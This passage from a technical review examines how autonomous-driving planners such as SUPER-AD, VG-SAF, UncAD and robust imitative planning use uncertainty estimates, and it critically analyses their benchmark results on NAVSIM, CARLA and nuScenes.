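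Suppose path A crosses 30 cells with p = 0.99 and one with p = 0.6, while path B crosses 31 cells with p = 0.9. Path A scores 0.50 and path B scores 0.71, so B ranks higher. If errors in different cells were independent, A would be the better choice, because the whole path would be drivable 44% of the time, against 4% for B. But neighbouring cells tend to be wrong together, as when the network misplaces a kerb. In the extreme case, the chance that a whole path is drivable equals that of its worst cell, which makes B the better choice at 90% against 60%. Scoring a path by its minimum therefore works well for misplaced road edges but much less well for scattered noise, where a single cell wrongly marked as doubtful can turn the car away from a good path.

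A map of drivable surface also doesn't show which side of the road is correct. If a shadow lowers p to 0.8 in the car's own lane, a path there scores 0.58, while a path in a sunlit oncoming lane might score 0.95. Ryu and colleagues add a lane-following term to the training loss to counter this bias. One part teaches the planner when to follow the centreline, by comparing each point of its path with the nearest point on the human driver's path. The other penalises distance from the centreline only where the human was following it, so it doesn't penalise turns and lane changes.

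### Results on NAVSIM

The NAVSIM benchmark uses recorded scenes from real roads. The planner receives the sensor data and proposes a path for the next four seconds, and a simulator moves the car along it. *S2Planner* (2026) gives the scoring formula of the first version:

PDMS = NC · DAC · (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC stands for no at-fault collision, DAC for staying on the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for time to collision and C for comfort. Leaving the road gives a score of zero for the scene, however good the rest of the path is. A safe, comfortable path with a progress score of 0.8 earns 0.92. The second version, EPDMS, adds items such as traffic lights and lane keeping. It also ignores violations that the human driver committed in the same scene, as *Adaptive-WAM* (2026) explains.

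Ryu and colleagues compare SUPER-AD with planners that combine cameras and a laser scanner, including DiffusionDrive, WoTE and TransFuser. LAW is the best of the earlier camera-only planners in their comparison. The scores below are percentages.

| Planner | Sensors | Full test, PDMS | Full test, EPDMS | Difficult scenes, EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUPER-AD | Cameras | 87.7 | 84.3 | 69.7 |
| DiffusionDrive | Cameras and laser | 88.1 | 84.0 | 66.2 |
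| WoTE | Cameras and laser | 88.3 | 83.3 | 67.3 |
| TransFuser | Cameras and laser | 84.0 | 80.4 | 55.3 |
| LAW | Cameras | 84.6 | – | – |
| Human driver | – | – | 89.7 | 89.7 |

The difficult scenes come from two subsets. Navhard, introduced by *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), includes situations such as unprotected turns and dense traffic. Navsafe, from *Centaur* (2025), contains scenes that match pre-crash situations catalogued by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The printed percentages are consistent with a total of 557 scenes, in which one traffic-light violation lowers the result by 0.18 points. If that total is right, SUPER-AD left the drivable area in about 90 scenes and DiffusionDrive in 117, a substantial difference given that SUPER-AD uses fewer sensors.

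Ryu and colleagues don't report results for the two subsets separately, so the advantage could come mostly from one of them. The pooled score also isn't comparable with official navhard scores. The official test has two stages, and the second uses synthetic camera views of what might happen next, according to *MOJITO* (2026). *UniUncer* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for a camera-only DiffusionDrive of 65.5 in the first stage, 39.6 in the second and 25.9 overall. The table's 66.2 is close to the first-stage score, which suggests that the pooled test used only recorded scenes.

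Some planners outside this comparison score higher on the full test. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) lists a PDMS of 93.5 for the planner DriveSuprim. *PerceptDrive* (2026) reports 90.4 with a single front camera and no scoring of candidate paths. These results show that a planner can score higher than SUPER-AD without a map like the one it uses, but they don't show that the map is useless, because the systems differ in many other ways.

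### How much the uncertainty contributes

Two ablation tables, which remove parts of the system and test what remains, can be combined into one comparison on the difficult scenes:

| EPDMS | Without lane term | With lane term |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation map without uncertainty | 66.55 | 67.78 |
| Segmentation map with uncertainty | 69.19 | 69.74 |

The same camera network without the segmentation map scored 59.70. Adding an ordinary map raised the score by 6.85 points, more than twice the gain from adding uncertainty to the map, which was 2.64 points without the lane term and 1.96 with it. The lane term added 1.23 points without uncertainty and 0.55 with it. Raising one scene from zero to a perfect score adds 0.18 points, so a gain of 0.55 is equivalent to three scenes improving that much, and 1.96 to eleven. The tables don't report variation between training runs, and chance could easily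 account for the lane term's 0.55-point gain in the full system.

It is also unclear whether the version without uncertainty used ordinary probabilities to weight and discard paths. If it did, the two-point gain measures the value of the learned spread. Otherwise, the gain also includes the benefit of checking paths against a map of any kind.

Some of the gain came with a drop in progress, from 84.78 to 83.32, when the planner used uncertainty along with the lane term. The minimum rule could explain this, because a slower path may end before it reaches an uncertain cell and so avoid that cell's low score.

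### What a four-second test leaves out

In NAVSIM, the planner produces one path, and the car follows it without replanning while other vehicles repeat their recorded motion. *BLUE* (2026) notes that such a test does not model long-term interaction or errors that build up. NAVSIM cannot show whether a doubtful patch of road makes the car switch between candidate paths from frame to frame, or whether a driver behind would hit the car if it braked for that patch. A car that stops short makes less progress during the four-second test, but the test ends too soon to show whether it would ever move on.

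The second stage of navhard partly fills this gap by scoring follow-up scenes rendered in advance, with the most weight on those that start near the end of the planner's first path. *ManeuverFlow* (2026) uses a fuller test, WorldEngine, in which a planner drives through 288 rebuilt high-risk scenes and replans among replayed and reactive traffic. Running SUPER-AD in WorldEngine with and without its uncertainty map would show whether the advantage lasts beyond one path.

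### Does the spread grow when the image is damaged?

Ryu and colleagues come closest to a corruption test with one illustrated scene in severe weather, where the version with uncertainty plans a more cautious path than the version without it. They report no measurements with added noise, fog, dirt or an attacker. Such tests need little equipment. For instance, *FlowAD* (2026) added random noise to a planner's camera images and separately changed its camera parameters by up to 5%.

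Noise may well degrade SUPER-AD's planner, because it is based on DiffusionDrive, which is sensitive to noise. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, adapting DiffusionDrive to severe noise recovered only 15.0% of its lost path accuracy and removed only 28.6% of the added collision risk.

SUPER-AD can compensate only if damage to the image pushes the affected cells towards p = 0.5. The network learns to predict values near 0.5 where ordinary images are ambiguous, such as far down the road or behind a truck, and it may learn to do so in rain if the training data include rain. The loss does not determine whether the spread should rise or fall for noise unlike anything in training.

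Kendall and Gal's results give reason for doubt, because their aleatoric estimate did not rise when a network trained outdoors was given indoor scenes. SUPER-AD's estimator follows their method, but their experiment involved distance estimation in unfamiliar places, so it doesn't settle what happens with a muddy lens. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (2018) compared several uncertainty measures in a driving simulator and found mutual information the most promising predictor of crashes. Mutual information is high when repeated runs of a network each give a confident prediction but the predictions disagree, so it measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model itself. SUPER-AD doesn't measure this, and Ryu and colleagues leave it to future work.

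If the spread doesn't grow, the map can show high confidence where it is wrong. A grass verge with p = 0.95 scores 0.82, so the planner prefers a path across it to a path along real road with p = 0.9. Training on known damage could teach the network to widen its spread, though an attacker might still be able to keep it narrow.

If the spread does grow, the benefit depends on how much of the view is damaged. Mud on a left-facing camera would lower the scores of cells on the left, and the planner would favour paths further right. Heavy noise on every camera could bring all cells close to 0.5. The weights would then no longer distinguish between the candidate paths, and the car would need a fallback even if the uncertainty estimate were perfect.

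### Uncertainty at road boundaries

An earlier planner, described by Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *UncAD*, attaches uncertainty to the lines on its map. It represents each boundary or lane divider as a chain of 20 points and predicts a position μ and a scale b for each coordinate of every point. The training loss per coordinate is

loss = log(2b) + |true position − μ| / b

This loss is the counterpart of the Gaussian loss for a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. The distribution's scales define an ellipse around each point that shows where the boundary might be. UncAD gives its planner these scales as an input and later sets a candidate path's score to zero if the path runs too close to where a boundary is likely to be.

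To check a path, UncAD applies a formula similar to the training loss to the path's own points and treats a low value as dangerous. If the formula is the same as the loss, the planner could reject a path when uncertainty is moderate but accept it when uncertainty is severe. In one dimension, a path one metre from the estimated boundary gets 4.1 when b is 0.2 metres, 1.7 when b is 1 metre and 2.1 when b is 3 metres, so a cutoff of 2 would reject it only in the second case. The value rises again in the third because the probability is spread so thinly. A badly damaged image might produce uncertainty that severe.

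Yang and colleagues tested UncAD in open loop on nuScenes, another set of recorded drives. Adding it to a planner called VAD reduced collisions from 0.23% to 0.17% and conflicts with the edge of the drivable area from 1.39% to 0.80%. Estimating uncertainty without the other changes cut conflicts to 1.01%, but collisions rose slightly, to 0.25%. The final step, adding the path check, reduced conflicts from 1.06% to 0.80%. Yang and colleagues also show examples in rain and at night but, like Ryu and colleagues, do not measure performance on damaged images.

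Ryu and colleagues object that UncAD estimates uncertainty only at the boundary points its network predicts, so a boundary it misses has no uncertainty ellipse. In their ablation with the camera network, line-based uncertainty scored 59.02, a segmentation map without uncertainty scored 66.55, and cell-based uncertainty scored 69.19. About three quarters of the ten-point gap between the two uncertainty methods may therefore come from the type of map, which makes the gap much weaker evidence about where uncertainty belongs than it first appears.

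### Carrying uncertainty about vehicles forward

UniUncer extends the Laplace estimate from map lines to other vehicles, estimating a position and scale for the centre and each corner of a vehicle. It feeds these estimates to the planner and also uses them to control a gate, which is a set of learned weights between 0 and 1. The gate determines how much the planner relies on past information, such as the car's own recent speed, so the planner can adjust its use of that information when the current view is uncertain.

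Gao and colleagues added UniUncer to DiffusionDrive and raised the official navhard score from 25.9 to 28.7. All of the gain came from the second stage, which rose from 39.6 to 43.4, while the first stage fell from 65.5 to 64.1. Gao and colleagues credit the uncertainty estimate with handling artefacts in the second stage's rendered images, which can confuse perception. This result is the closest any of these planners comes to a measured benefit on flawed images, though rendering artefacts are a poor substitute for fog or a dirty lens.

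The vehicle uncertainty alone brought the score to 26.7, and adding the gate raised it by another 2.0 points. Gao and colleagues did not test a gate that ignores uncertainty, so better use of the car's history might explain much of the improvement. On nuScenes, adding only the vehicle uncertainty to another planner, SparseDrive, improved path accuracy but raised collisions from 0.08% to 0.11%. The full system lowered them to 0.07%. Like Ryu and colleagues, Gao and colleagues leave epistemic uncertainty for unfamiliar inputs to later work.

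In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) tested a planner in a reactive closed-loop driving simulation without camera images. They gave it forecasts from two similar networks, one that had learned to use the probability that an object is a car, a pedestrian and so on, and one that ignored it. With forecasts eight seconds ahead, the planner scored 0.79 with the first network, 0.55 with the second, and 0.72 with a simple assumption that everyone keeps their current speed and direction.

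Shah and colleagues attribute the result to better-calibrated uncertainty, but both networks had a calibration error of 0.13 in this setting. The first network's forecasts were narrower and gave more probability to what happened. The test data contained no class probabilities, so that network could not use the extra input it had trained with. The experiment is better evidence for the value of good forecasts than for the value of passing uncertainty forward.

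A second experiment changed the size of the uncertainty directly. The planner keeps clear of the area where each vehicle will probably be, so a larger variance means a wider margin. Multiplying the first network's variances by five reduced the driving score from 0.73 to 0.64. Dividing them by three raised it to 0.77, but that increase could be due to chance. The average time to collision also fell, from 3.2 seconds with the original variances to 2.0 with the enlarged ones, despite the wider margins.

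## Discounting damaged parts of the camera image

*Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* describes VG-SAF, a system whose training loss requires the network to report more uncertainty where mud or noise has damaged the camera image more. Its designers damage the training images themselves, so they know how badly each pixel is damaged. SUPER-AD's training loss has no such requirement, and SUPER-AD uses uncertainty only to score finished paths. VG-SAF uses it earlier, to weaken damaged regions of the image before combining the camera data with data from a laser scanner (LiDAR).

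### Eight faults and a damage mask

VG-SAF uses one front camera and a LiDAR, and arranges the LiDAR measurements as a top-down grid. During training, a program adds one of eight faults to the camera image and produces a mask, M, with a value for every pixel, from 0 for untouched to 1 for destroyed. The severity of the fault is the average of the mask. Mud that destroys a fifth of the pixels has a severity of 20%, and so does dim light that damages every pixel by 0.2.

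The last two columns of the table cover the most severe third of the test cases for each fault. The last one compares the camera's average uncertainty with its level on undamaged images.

| Fault | What it imitates | Severity in training (%) | Severity in test (%) | Uncertainty relative to clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal drop | Power loss, glare or snow over the whole frame | 100 | 100 | 37.5× |
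| Motion blur | Vibration | 23–68 | 91 | 29.1× |
| Exposure spots | Lens flare | 10–45 | 70 | 22.8× |
| Occlusion | Mud or debris on the lens | 5–30 | 59 | 11.8× |
| Low light | Dusk or night | 30–65 | 60 | 7.1× |
| Noise patches | Sensor noise in the dark | 10–40 | 45 | 5.8× |
| Ghosting | Reflections in the lens | 15–35 | 31 | 3.6× |
| Colour shift | Wrong white balance | 1–7 | 11 | 1.1× |

The network labels the image (road, vehicle and so on) and estimates depth, with a variance V for each output at every pixel. It processes a clean and a damaged copy of the same scene, and the training target for the damaged copy is

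log V_target = log V_clean + αM

For the camera, α is 3, so the target variance is about 20 times the clean value at a destroyed pixel and 4.5 times at a half-damaged one. An ordinary uncertainty loss would instead tie the variance to the network's errors. According to the VG-SAF paper, those errors are an unstable guide in badly damaged regions, where the image may contain too little evidence to learn from. VG-SAF also multiplies the ordinary loss on the damaged copy by 1 − M, so labeling errors at badly damaged pixels add little to the loss.

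The mask measures how damaged the image is, not how much that damage endangers the car. The designers suggest that uncertainty barely rises for colour shifts because the network is insensitive to them. But the network is trained to raise uncertainty only slightly, since the target at a severity of 11% is only about 1.4 times the clean value. If a colour shift made red lights hard to recognise, the mask would still show only mild damage.

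The designers also had to prevent severe damage from driving uncertainty to its minimum across the whole frame. The cause was batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales a network's internal values using running averages. Training on clean and damaged images together produced averages that fitted neither. Freezing the averages solved the problem, but the failure shows that even a network trained to recognise damage can be most confident when the image is severely damaged.

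### The local gate and the trust weights

VG-SAF divides the camera image into 110 blocks of 32 by 32 pixels and gives each block the highest variance found inside it, after scaling the variances by their averages on clean images. The local gate then multiplies the block's features by

gate = exp(−η · V)

where η is a positive number learned in training. Take an invented η of 0.2. A clean block with V = 1 keeps 82% of its strength, and a muddy block with V = 12 keeps 9%. Because the block takes its highest variance, a small spot of mud can suppress all of it, including any clear road next to the spot.

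A second pair of weights divides trust between the two sensors. For each sensor, VG-SAF takes the variance that a quarter of its blocks fall below, which stays low if mud covers half of the lens but rises if the whole frame goes dark. Suppose this value is 20 for the camera and 1 for the LiDAR, with an invented gain of 0.1 for both. The camera's share is

e^(−2) / (e^(−2) + e^(−0.1)) ≈ 0.13

VG-SAF rescales each share to between 0.15 and 0.85, giving the camera 0.24 and the LiDAR 0.76. A damaged sensor keeps some influence because it may still show a lane line or a traffic light. VG-SAF multiplies each block's gate by its sensor's share, averages the weighted features for each sensor and plans four waypoints from the result. The whole process takes 34 milliseconds per frame because the variance comes from a single run of the network.

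Earlier work applied uncertainty to detected objects. *Leveraging Uncertainties for Deep Multi-modal Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020) combined camera and LiDAR data but modelled uncertainty only for the LiDAR. Lou, Song and colleagues (2023) estimated it for both sensors in *Uncertainty-Encoded Multi-Modal Fusion for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*. Their module, UMoE, uses the estimates to revise each detection's confidence score before the two sensors' detections are combined.

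The two sensors' raw uncertainties aren't comparable. In dense fog, the position uncertainty of the camera's false detections rose sharply, while the LiDAR's fell slightly. UMoE therefore processes each sensor's scores in a separate small network (an "expert") before a shared network sets the new confidence. On 88 foggy scenes, UMoE raised the precision score for cars of moderate difficulty from 31.9 to 35.5 with one pair of detectors and from 27.8 to 37.2 with another. It needed ten dropout runs per image, which slowed the camera detector from about 40 images a second to 6. Lou and colleagues tested only detection and left the effect on driving to future work.

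### Driving with damaged sensors

VG-SAF was tested in closed loop on Longest6, a set of 36 CARLA routes that average 1.5 kilometres. One camera fault and one LiDAR fault were drawn for each route and applied to every frame. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by an infraction score, which starts at 1 and shrinks with each violation. The table gives averages over three runs. Because the scores were multiplied before averaging, the average driving score may not equal the product of the other two averages.

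| Damage | System | Driving score | Route completed (%) | Infraction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Camera only | 18.4 | 73.2 | 0.25 |
| | Equal-weight fusion | 14.7 | 68.5 | 0.22 |
| | TransFuser | 32.1 | 84.6 | 0.40 |
| | VG-SAF | 42.6 | 91.2 | 0.51 |
| LiDAR | LiDAR only | 16.8 | 67.4 | 0.23 |
| | Equal-weight fusion | 16.2 | 71.8 | 0.24 |
| | TransFuser | 36.4 | 88.7 | 0.44 |
| | VG-SAF | 44.9 | 92.5 | 0.53 |
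| Both | Equal-weight fusion | 10.8 | 62.3 | 0.18 |
| | TransFuser | 24.5 | 77.4 | 0.34 |
| | VG-SAF | 38.2 | 86.8 | 0.47 |

VG-SAF beats TransFuser by 10.5 points with a damaged camera, 8.5 with a damaged LiDAR and 13.7 with both damaged. But the scores have standard deviations of 5 to 7 points between runs. If the runs are independent, none of the three differences is significant at the 5% level on its own, although all three favour VG-SAF. VG-SAF's infraction score is near 0.5, so violations still remove about half of its points.

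The designers give no scores for undamaged sensors, so it is impossible to tell how much of VG-SAF's lead comes from coping with damage and how much it would have had without any. They say that all systems share the same training data, but not whether the baselines also trained with the added faults. In the experiment by Grabowsky and colleagues, training on faults accounted for the largest improvement, and the explicit warning added nothing to it. VG-SAF's lead could likewise come from training on faults.

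An ablation gives more direct evidence for the weights. The designers ran the trained network on the same frames with its weights switched on or off and measured how far the planned waypoints were from the correct ones. With both sensors about 50% damaged, the median error was about 1.3 metres with no weights, 0.4 metres with the trust weights alone and 0.3 metres with both mechanisms. The local gate alone gave about 0.7 metres, judging by the reported ratio between the two. The test may exaggerate the benefit, since the network was never trained to plan without the weights. It also compares plans frame by frame, so it doesn't show how many collisions either mechanism prevents.

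VG-SAF's weights change surprisingly little when the camera is damaged. Damaging only the LiDAR, to a severity of 90%, cut its average weight from 0.25 to 0.01. Damaging only the camera to the same severity cut its weight from 0.50 to 0.38, still above the undamaged LiDAR's 0.34. The LiDAR's rise from 0.25 to 0.34 must have come from the trust weights, because its own gate had no damage to respond to. This implies that the local gate weakened the camera's features by at most about 14%. When both sensors were damaged, the camera's weight even increased. The designers attribute the imbalance to the LiDAR's uncertainty, which rises much more at the same severity. UMoE's separate experts were meant to solve this problem of scale, which VG-SAF still has.

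### How new were the test faults?

The tests used new routes and random seeds, and some faults were more severe than in training, but they were the same eight types. A network that recognises artificial mud at 30% severity will probably recognise it at 59%. The ablation went a little further by using plain random and elliptical masks that match no fault exactly. Real dirt can differ in texture and can spread or dry during a drive, whereas each simulated fault lasted for the whole route. The VG-SAF paper states that its tests do not establish whether the system can detect unfamiliar faults in the real world.

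The catalogue also includes no adversarial attacks. A misleading patch on the road does not damage the image, so its mask would be zero, and this training does not teach the network to raise its uncertainty there.

### A warning that does not change the speed

VG-SAF also produces one overall uncertainty, V_wp, for the planned waypoints. It calculates this from the combined features and the highest variance in each sensor's data, so a single badly damaged region can raise it. The training loss per waypoint is

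loss = error / V_wp + 2 log V_wp

where the error adds up the forward and sideways distances from the correct waypoint. The loss is lowest when V_wp is half the expected error. An expected error of 0.4 metres gives 0.2, and one of 2 metres gives 1.

VG-SAF outputs this uncertainty estimate alongside the waypoints but does not use it to adjust the car's speed. Its designers suggest passing the estimate to a safety controller, which they did not build. The Longest6 scores therefore come from a car that follows its planned path regardless of how high the uncertainty is.

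The network could still slow the car by placing waypoints closer together, but its training targets don't encourage this. They come from an autopilot with access to the simulator's data, and they stay the same when the program damages the image. If glare hides a traffic light, for example, and the autopilot drove on in seven out of ten similar training frames, the loss favours the median answer. The network therefore learns to plan a normal drive through the junction and raise V_wp. To slow down, it would need cautious targets for damaged images, a reward that penalises collisions, or a separate speed rule.

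### Using stored images of the route

A planner can also replace some of the missing information. PriorEye stores encoded street-level photographs at five-metre intervals and retrieves about 20 of them for the next 100 metres of the route. If snow on the lens hides a stop sign, for example, a photograph from the previous summer may still show it. An attention mechanism weights each retrieved image by its relevance to the planner's internal features, and a learned gate controls how much of the result to add to those features.

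With five kinds of simulated dirt and frost on the cameras, the driving score fell by an average of 20.6% for the original planner and 13.9% with stored images. The improvement was largest in heavy mud, where the drop shrank from 53.2% to 32.5%, and smallest in frost, where it shrank from 22.9% to 21.6%. These scores come from NAVSIM's two-stage test, in which the car does not drive continuously.

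PriorEye also guards against bad stored photographs by letting the planner attend to a set of learned fallback values that don't depend on the location. When the experimenters swapped the photographs for ones taken 500 metres away, the share of attention on the fallback rose from 29% to 97%. The driving score fell by 6.8% to 45.3, close to the 44.9 the planner achieves with no stored photographs. In a version without the fallback, the score fell by 19.6%. So the planner can largely ignore photographs that are obviously wrong. A photograph of the right street taken before a stop sign was added would be harder to reject, and stored photographs can't show a pedestrian who is crossing now.

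### Adjusting the network on the road

*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* presents P²-TTA, a method that changes the planner's parameters while the planner is running. By the paper's parameter counts, it adjusts only about 0.01% of them, in the layers that rescale internal values, and it takes 20 milliseconds per frame on average. Each adjustment aims to make the perception outputs more confident and to bring the position that the planner predicted a moment ago closer to where the car actually ended up. P²-TTA keeps an adjustment only if it reduces this position error.

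The recovery rates below are averages over six planners at the highest severity. They give the share of the added error that adaptation removed.

| Condition | Path error recovered (%) | Collisions recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 57.6 | 23.3 |
| Snow | 26.0 | 19.9 |
| Brightness change | 24.7 | 32.2 |

An average of percentages can give a lot of weight to tiny errors. Fog increased one planner's path error by only about a centimetre, but recovering 91% of that centimetre raised the average. Adaptation also takes time. In the tests with heavy random noise, it recovered nothing over the first five frames of a scene, so a sudden splash of mud would initially have its full effect.

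All of these weather results are open-loop, from recorded drives in nuScenes. In a recording, the car ends up where the human driver took it, so the position check gives the network some information about how the human drove. In closed loop, the car follows the planner's path instead. If that path leads toward the verge and the car follows it accurately, the predicted and actual positions agree, so the check corrects little.

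The closed-loop tests covered random noise but not fog, snow or changed brightness. They used ten routes from Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark that has 220 routes according to *Comfortably Stuck* (2026). Adaptation raised the driving scores of all five planners by 3.9 to 9.3 points. Across the five, 18 of 50 drives involved a collision without noise, 33 with noise, and 28 with noise and adaptation. Only one planner completed more routes successfully with adaptation. When P²-TTA's designers tried several configurations, they reported the highest-scoring one, which makes the improvement look larger than a user should expect.

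P²-TTA also treats uncertainty in the opposite way to VG-SAF. It changes the network to make the perception outputs more confident, though the paper acknowledges that confident outputs can still be wrong. If a fallback relied on the same confidence scores, adaptation could suppress the warning while the danger remained. A system with both adaptation and a fallback would need to take the warning from an unadapted copy of the network or from a separate sensor check.

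### When every camera is affected

VG-SAF's trust weights need a better sensor to shift trust to. A car with several cameras could divide trust among them, but a clear rear view cannot show what is in front of the car. If fog or darkness degrades every view, only the local gate and the overall uncertainty remain useful. The gate can weaken the bad features but can't restore the missing information. Lou and colleagues also expect limited benefit from their method when all sensors fail. The VG-SAF paper recommends a separate sensor-health signal or a fallback for a total loss of signal, because the gate can then no longer find any reliable region.

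The closest evidence for such a car is the camera-only system in the Longest6 table. With its one camera damaged, it covered 73% of the route on average, and violations reduced its score by about three quarters. It evidently kept driving in conditions it could not handle. The LiDAR-equipped systems did better with the same camera damage, but a camera-only car has no LiDAR to fall back on.

Stored photographs could still supply the road layout, and adaptation might recover part of the lost accuracy. Neither can reveal a car or pedestrian that the cameras don't show, so the speed has to come down. A simple rule would limit the speed v so that the car can stop within the distance d over which its perception is still reliable:

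v · t + v² / (2a) ≤ d

If, for illustration, the reaction time t is 0.5 seconds and the braking a is 5 metres per second squared, the car can drive at up to about 64 km/h when the reliable distance d is 40 metres, and about 28 km/h when it is 10 metres. VG-SAF's depth variances could provide a rough estimate of d, though its designers have not tried this. The rule protects the car only if the estimate falls when visibility does, which is also the issue in a US investigation of Tesla's cars. Stopping is also risky. A car that waits until d is close to zero has to stop in its lane, whereas one that reacts earlier may still see well enough to pull over.

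## Planning with several models and acting on their disagreement

VG-SAF learns to recognise damaged images, but a road can also be unfamiliar when the image is clear. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas et al., 2020) addresses this problem with robust imitative planning (RIP), in which an ensemble of separately trained models scores each candidate path before the car chooses one.

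### Worst score or average score

Each model learns from recorded expert driving how likely an expert would be to take a given path in a given scene. A path y is a series of positions s₁ … s_T, and the model multiplies the probabilities of the individual steps:

q(y | x) = p(s₁ | x) · p(s₂ | s₁, x) · … · p(s_T | s₁ … s_T₋₁, x)

Here x is the sensor data, and each factor is a Gaussian around the position the model expects next. Each model trains on its own random sample of the demonstrations. RIP then searches for the path that maximises

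score(y) = combineₖ [log qₖ(y | x)] + log p(goal | y)

The second term rewards paths that end near the goal set by the navigation system. "Combine" stands for either the worst-case rule, which takes the lowest of the models' log-likelihoods, or the averaging rule, which takes their mean.

Suppose a car trained in a town without roundabouts reaches its first one. In plan A, the car drives straight on, over the edge of the central island, while in plan B it slows down and follows the kerb. Both plans end equally close to the goal.

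| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | −1 | −1 | −9 | −3.7 | −9 |
| Plan B | −4 | −5 | −4 | −4.3 | −5 |

The averaging rule chooses A and the worst-case rule chooses B. Two models score A as much more like expert driving than B, but model 3 gives A an extremely low likelihood. Because the scores are logarithms, this one low likelihood also pulls the average down sharply, and the averaging rule would have chosen B if model 3 had given A a score of −12.

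RIP starts with a rough path and adjusts it step by step to raise the score. Filos and colleagues also tried choosing from a library of 64 stored paths, which was 20 times faster. This worked equally well in familiar scenes but was not useful in unfamiliar ones, presumably because the library came from the training town.

### Tests on unfamiliar roads

Filos and colleagues trained their planners on an autopilot's driving in one CARLA town and tested them on a new benchmark, CARNOVEL, which contains unusual turns, hills, roundabouts and a busy town. These scenes were new to the planners, but the sensor data had no added noise, dirt or attacks. The planners also use a laser scanner rather than a camera, so the results are only indirect evidence about driving with damaged camera images.

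The table gives the percentage of drives that reached the destination without an infraction. DIM (deep imitative model) is the same kind of planner with a single model. The best-case planner uses an ensemble but takes the highest score for each path instead of the lowest. The last column pools all 270 drives.

| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts | Busy town | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
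| DIM | 74 | 70 | 20 | 47 | 53 |
| RIP, best case | 69 | 75 | 6 | 51 | 51 |
| RIP, average | 84 | 98 | 38 | 65 | 70 |
| RIP, worst case | 87 | 88 | 42 | 63 | 69 |

The best-case planner also used several models but did no better than the single model, so the improvement must come from how RIP combines the scores. The results don't show that the worst-case rule is better than the average. By the printed percentages, the two succeeded in 186 and 188 drives.

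The paper's claim that RIP outperforms all the baselines is slightly too strong. In the busy town, a planner with access to the simulator's true state succeeded in 65.5% of drives, one more drive than RIP's better result. On the unusual turns, the averaging planner had about 40% more infractions per kilometre than DIM, though the error margins are wide.

In the roundabouts, the worst-case planner failed 29 of 50 times and the averaging planner 31 times. DIM had solved the standard CARLA benchmark of the time almost perfectly, so that benchmark was a poor test of how a planner handles new kinds of scenes. RIP can only choose well if its models give some safe path a good score. If none of them has learned to drive around an island, the path that scores best may still hit it.

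On the recorded nuScenes drives, the improvement was smaller. In Boston, the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's was 3.64 metres for DIM, 3.39 for the averaging rule and 3.29 for the worst-case rule. The error at the end of the path in Boston fell from 8.22 metres with DIM to 7.45 with the worst-case rule. In Singapore, it fell from 8.91 to 8.09. These tests were open-loop, and Filos and colleagues could not choose which scenes went into training, so they do not claim that the test scenes were unfamiliar.

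*Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) still used RIP as a state-of-the-art baseline, but RIP's results are now mainly of historical interest. *Mimir* (2025), which describes a newer planner, argues that ensembles take more resources to deploy because they require several trained models. The tests have also changed, and *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) lists NAVSIM, Bench2Drive and HUGSIM, which rebuilds real drives as photorealistic closed-loop simulations.

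CARNOVEL's closest successor is *Fail2Drive* (2026), a CARLA benchmark with 200 routes and 17 kinds of scenario absent from training. The success rates of seven recent driving models fell by an average of 22.8% on it, and the paper also criticises the models' lack of fallback behaviour. Newer planners have therefore not solved the problem RIP was meant to address.

### Asking an expert for help

RIP also measures how much the models disagree about a path:

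u(y) = varianceₖ [log qₖ(y | x)]

In the roundabout example, u is 14.2 for plan A and 0.2 for plan B. To test whether the variance could warn of a crash, Filos and colleagues collected 50 scenes per method that led to one and examined the uncertainty four seconds before it happened. They found that the variance was useful for detecting crashes in advance, but DIM's own likelihood was not.

In the adaptive version, AdaRIP, the car follows an expert's path when u for its own chosen path exceeds a threshold. AdaRIP then adds the expert's path to its data and updates the models. Filos and colleagues set the threshold on validation data to keep missed warnings at a chosen level. With the CARLA autopilot as the expert, success on the hardest tasks rose with the number of demonstrations. They acknowledge that AdaRIP needs many demonstrations and can forget what it learned earlier. On a real road,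 the expert would be a driver, who would have to be attentive and respond within seconds.

AdaRIP checks the models' disagreement only on the chosen path, so the rule used to choose the path affects when the car requests help. With a threshold of 5, the car in the example requests help under the averaging rule, which picks A, but drives on under the worst-case rule, which picks B. Driving on is reasonable if B is safe. However, if all three models gave the best available path a score of −9, the variance would be zero and the car would not request help, even though every model scored the path as very unlike expert driving.

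In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026) let the agent ask for help only during training. The agent learns to cross intersections without traffic lights in CARLA, and it asks an expert policy for advice when either kind of uncertainty exceeds a set percentile of its recent values. It then follows the expert for a short stretch and must wait before asking again. This raised the success rate by 5–7% over the same learner without advice.

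A moving threshold suits training, where uncertainty changes as the agent improves and the number of requests is limited. It would be a poor alarm on the road, because a long run of high uncertainty would raise the threshold. With a threshold at the 95th percentile, about one step in twenty would exceed it on a clear day, and about as many would after a while in fog.

### Following the most certain action

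In *Visual-based Autonomous Driving Deployment from a Stochastic and Uncertainty-aware Perspective*, Tai, Yun and colleagues (2019) use one driving policy and several versions of the camera image. They trained the policy in CARLA on images from three conditions (daytime, daytime after rain and a clear sunset) and tested it in heavy daytime rain.

A second network splits each rainy image into its content, such as the layout of the road and vehicles, and its style, which covers the look of the weather. It then redraws the content in the style of each of the three training conditions. For each redrawn image, the policy predicts steering, acceleration and braking, each with a variance learned through Kendall and Gal's aleatoric loss. For each control, the car uses the prediction with the lowest variance, so the steering may come from the sunset version and the braking from the daytime one.

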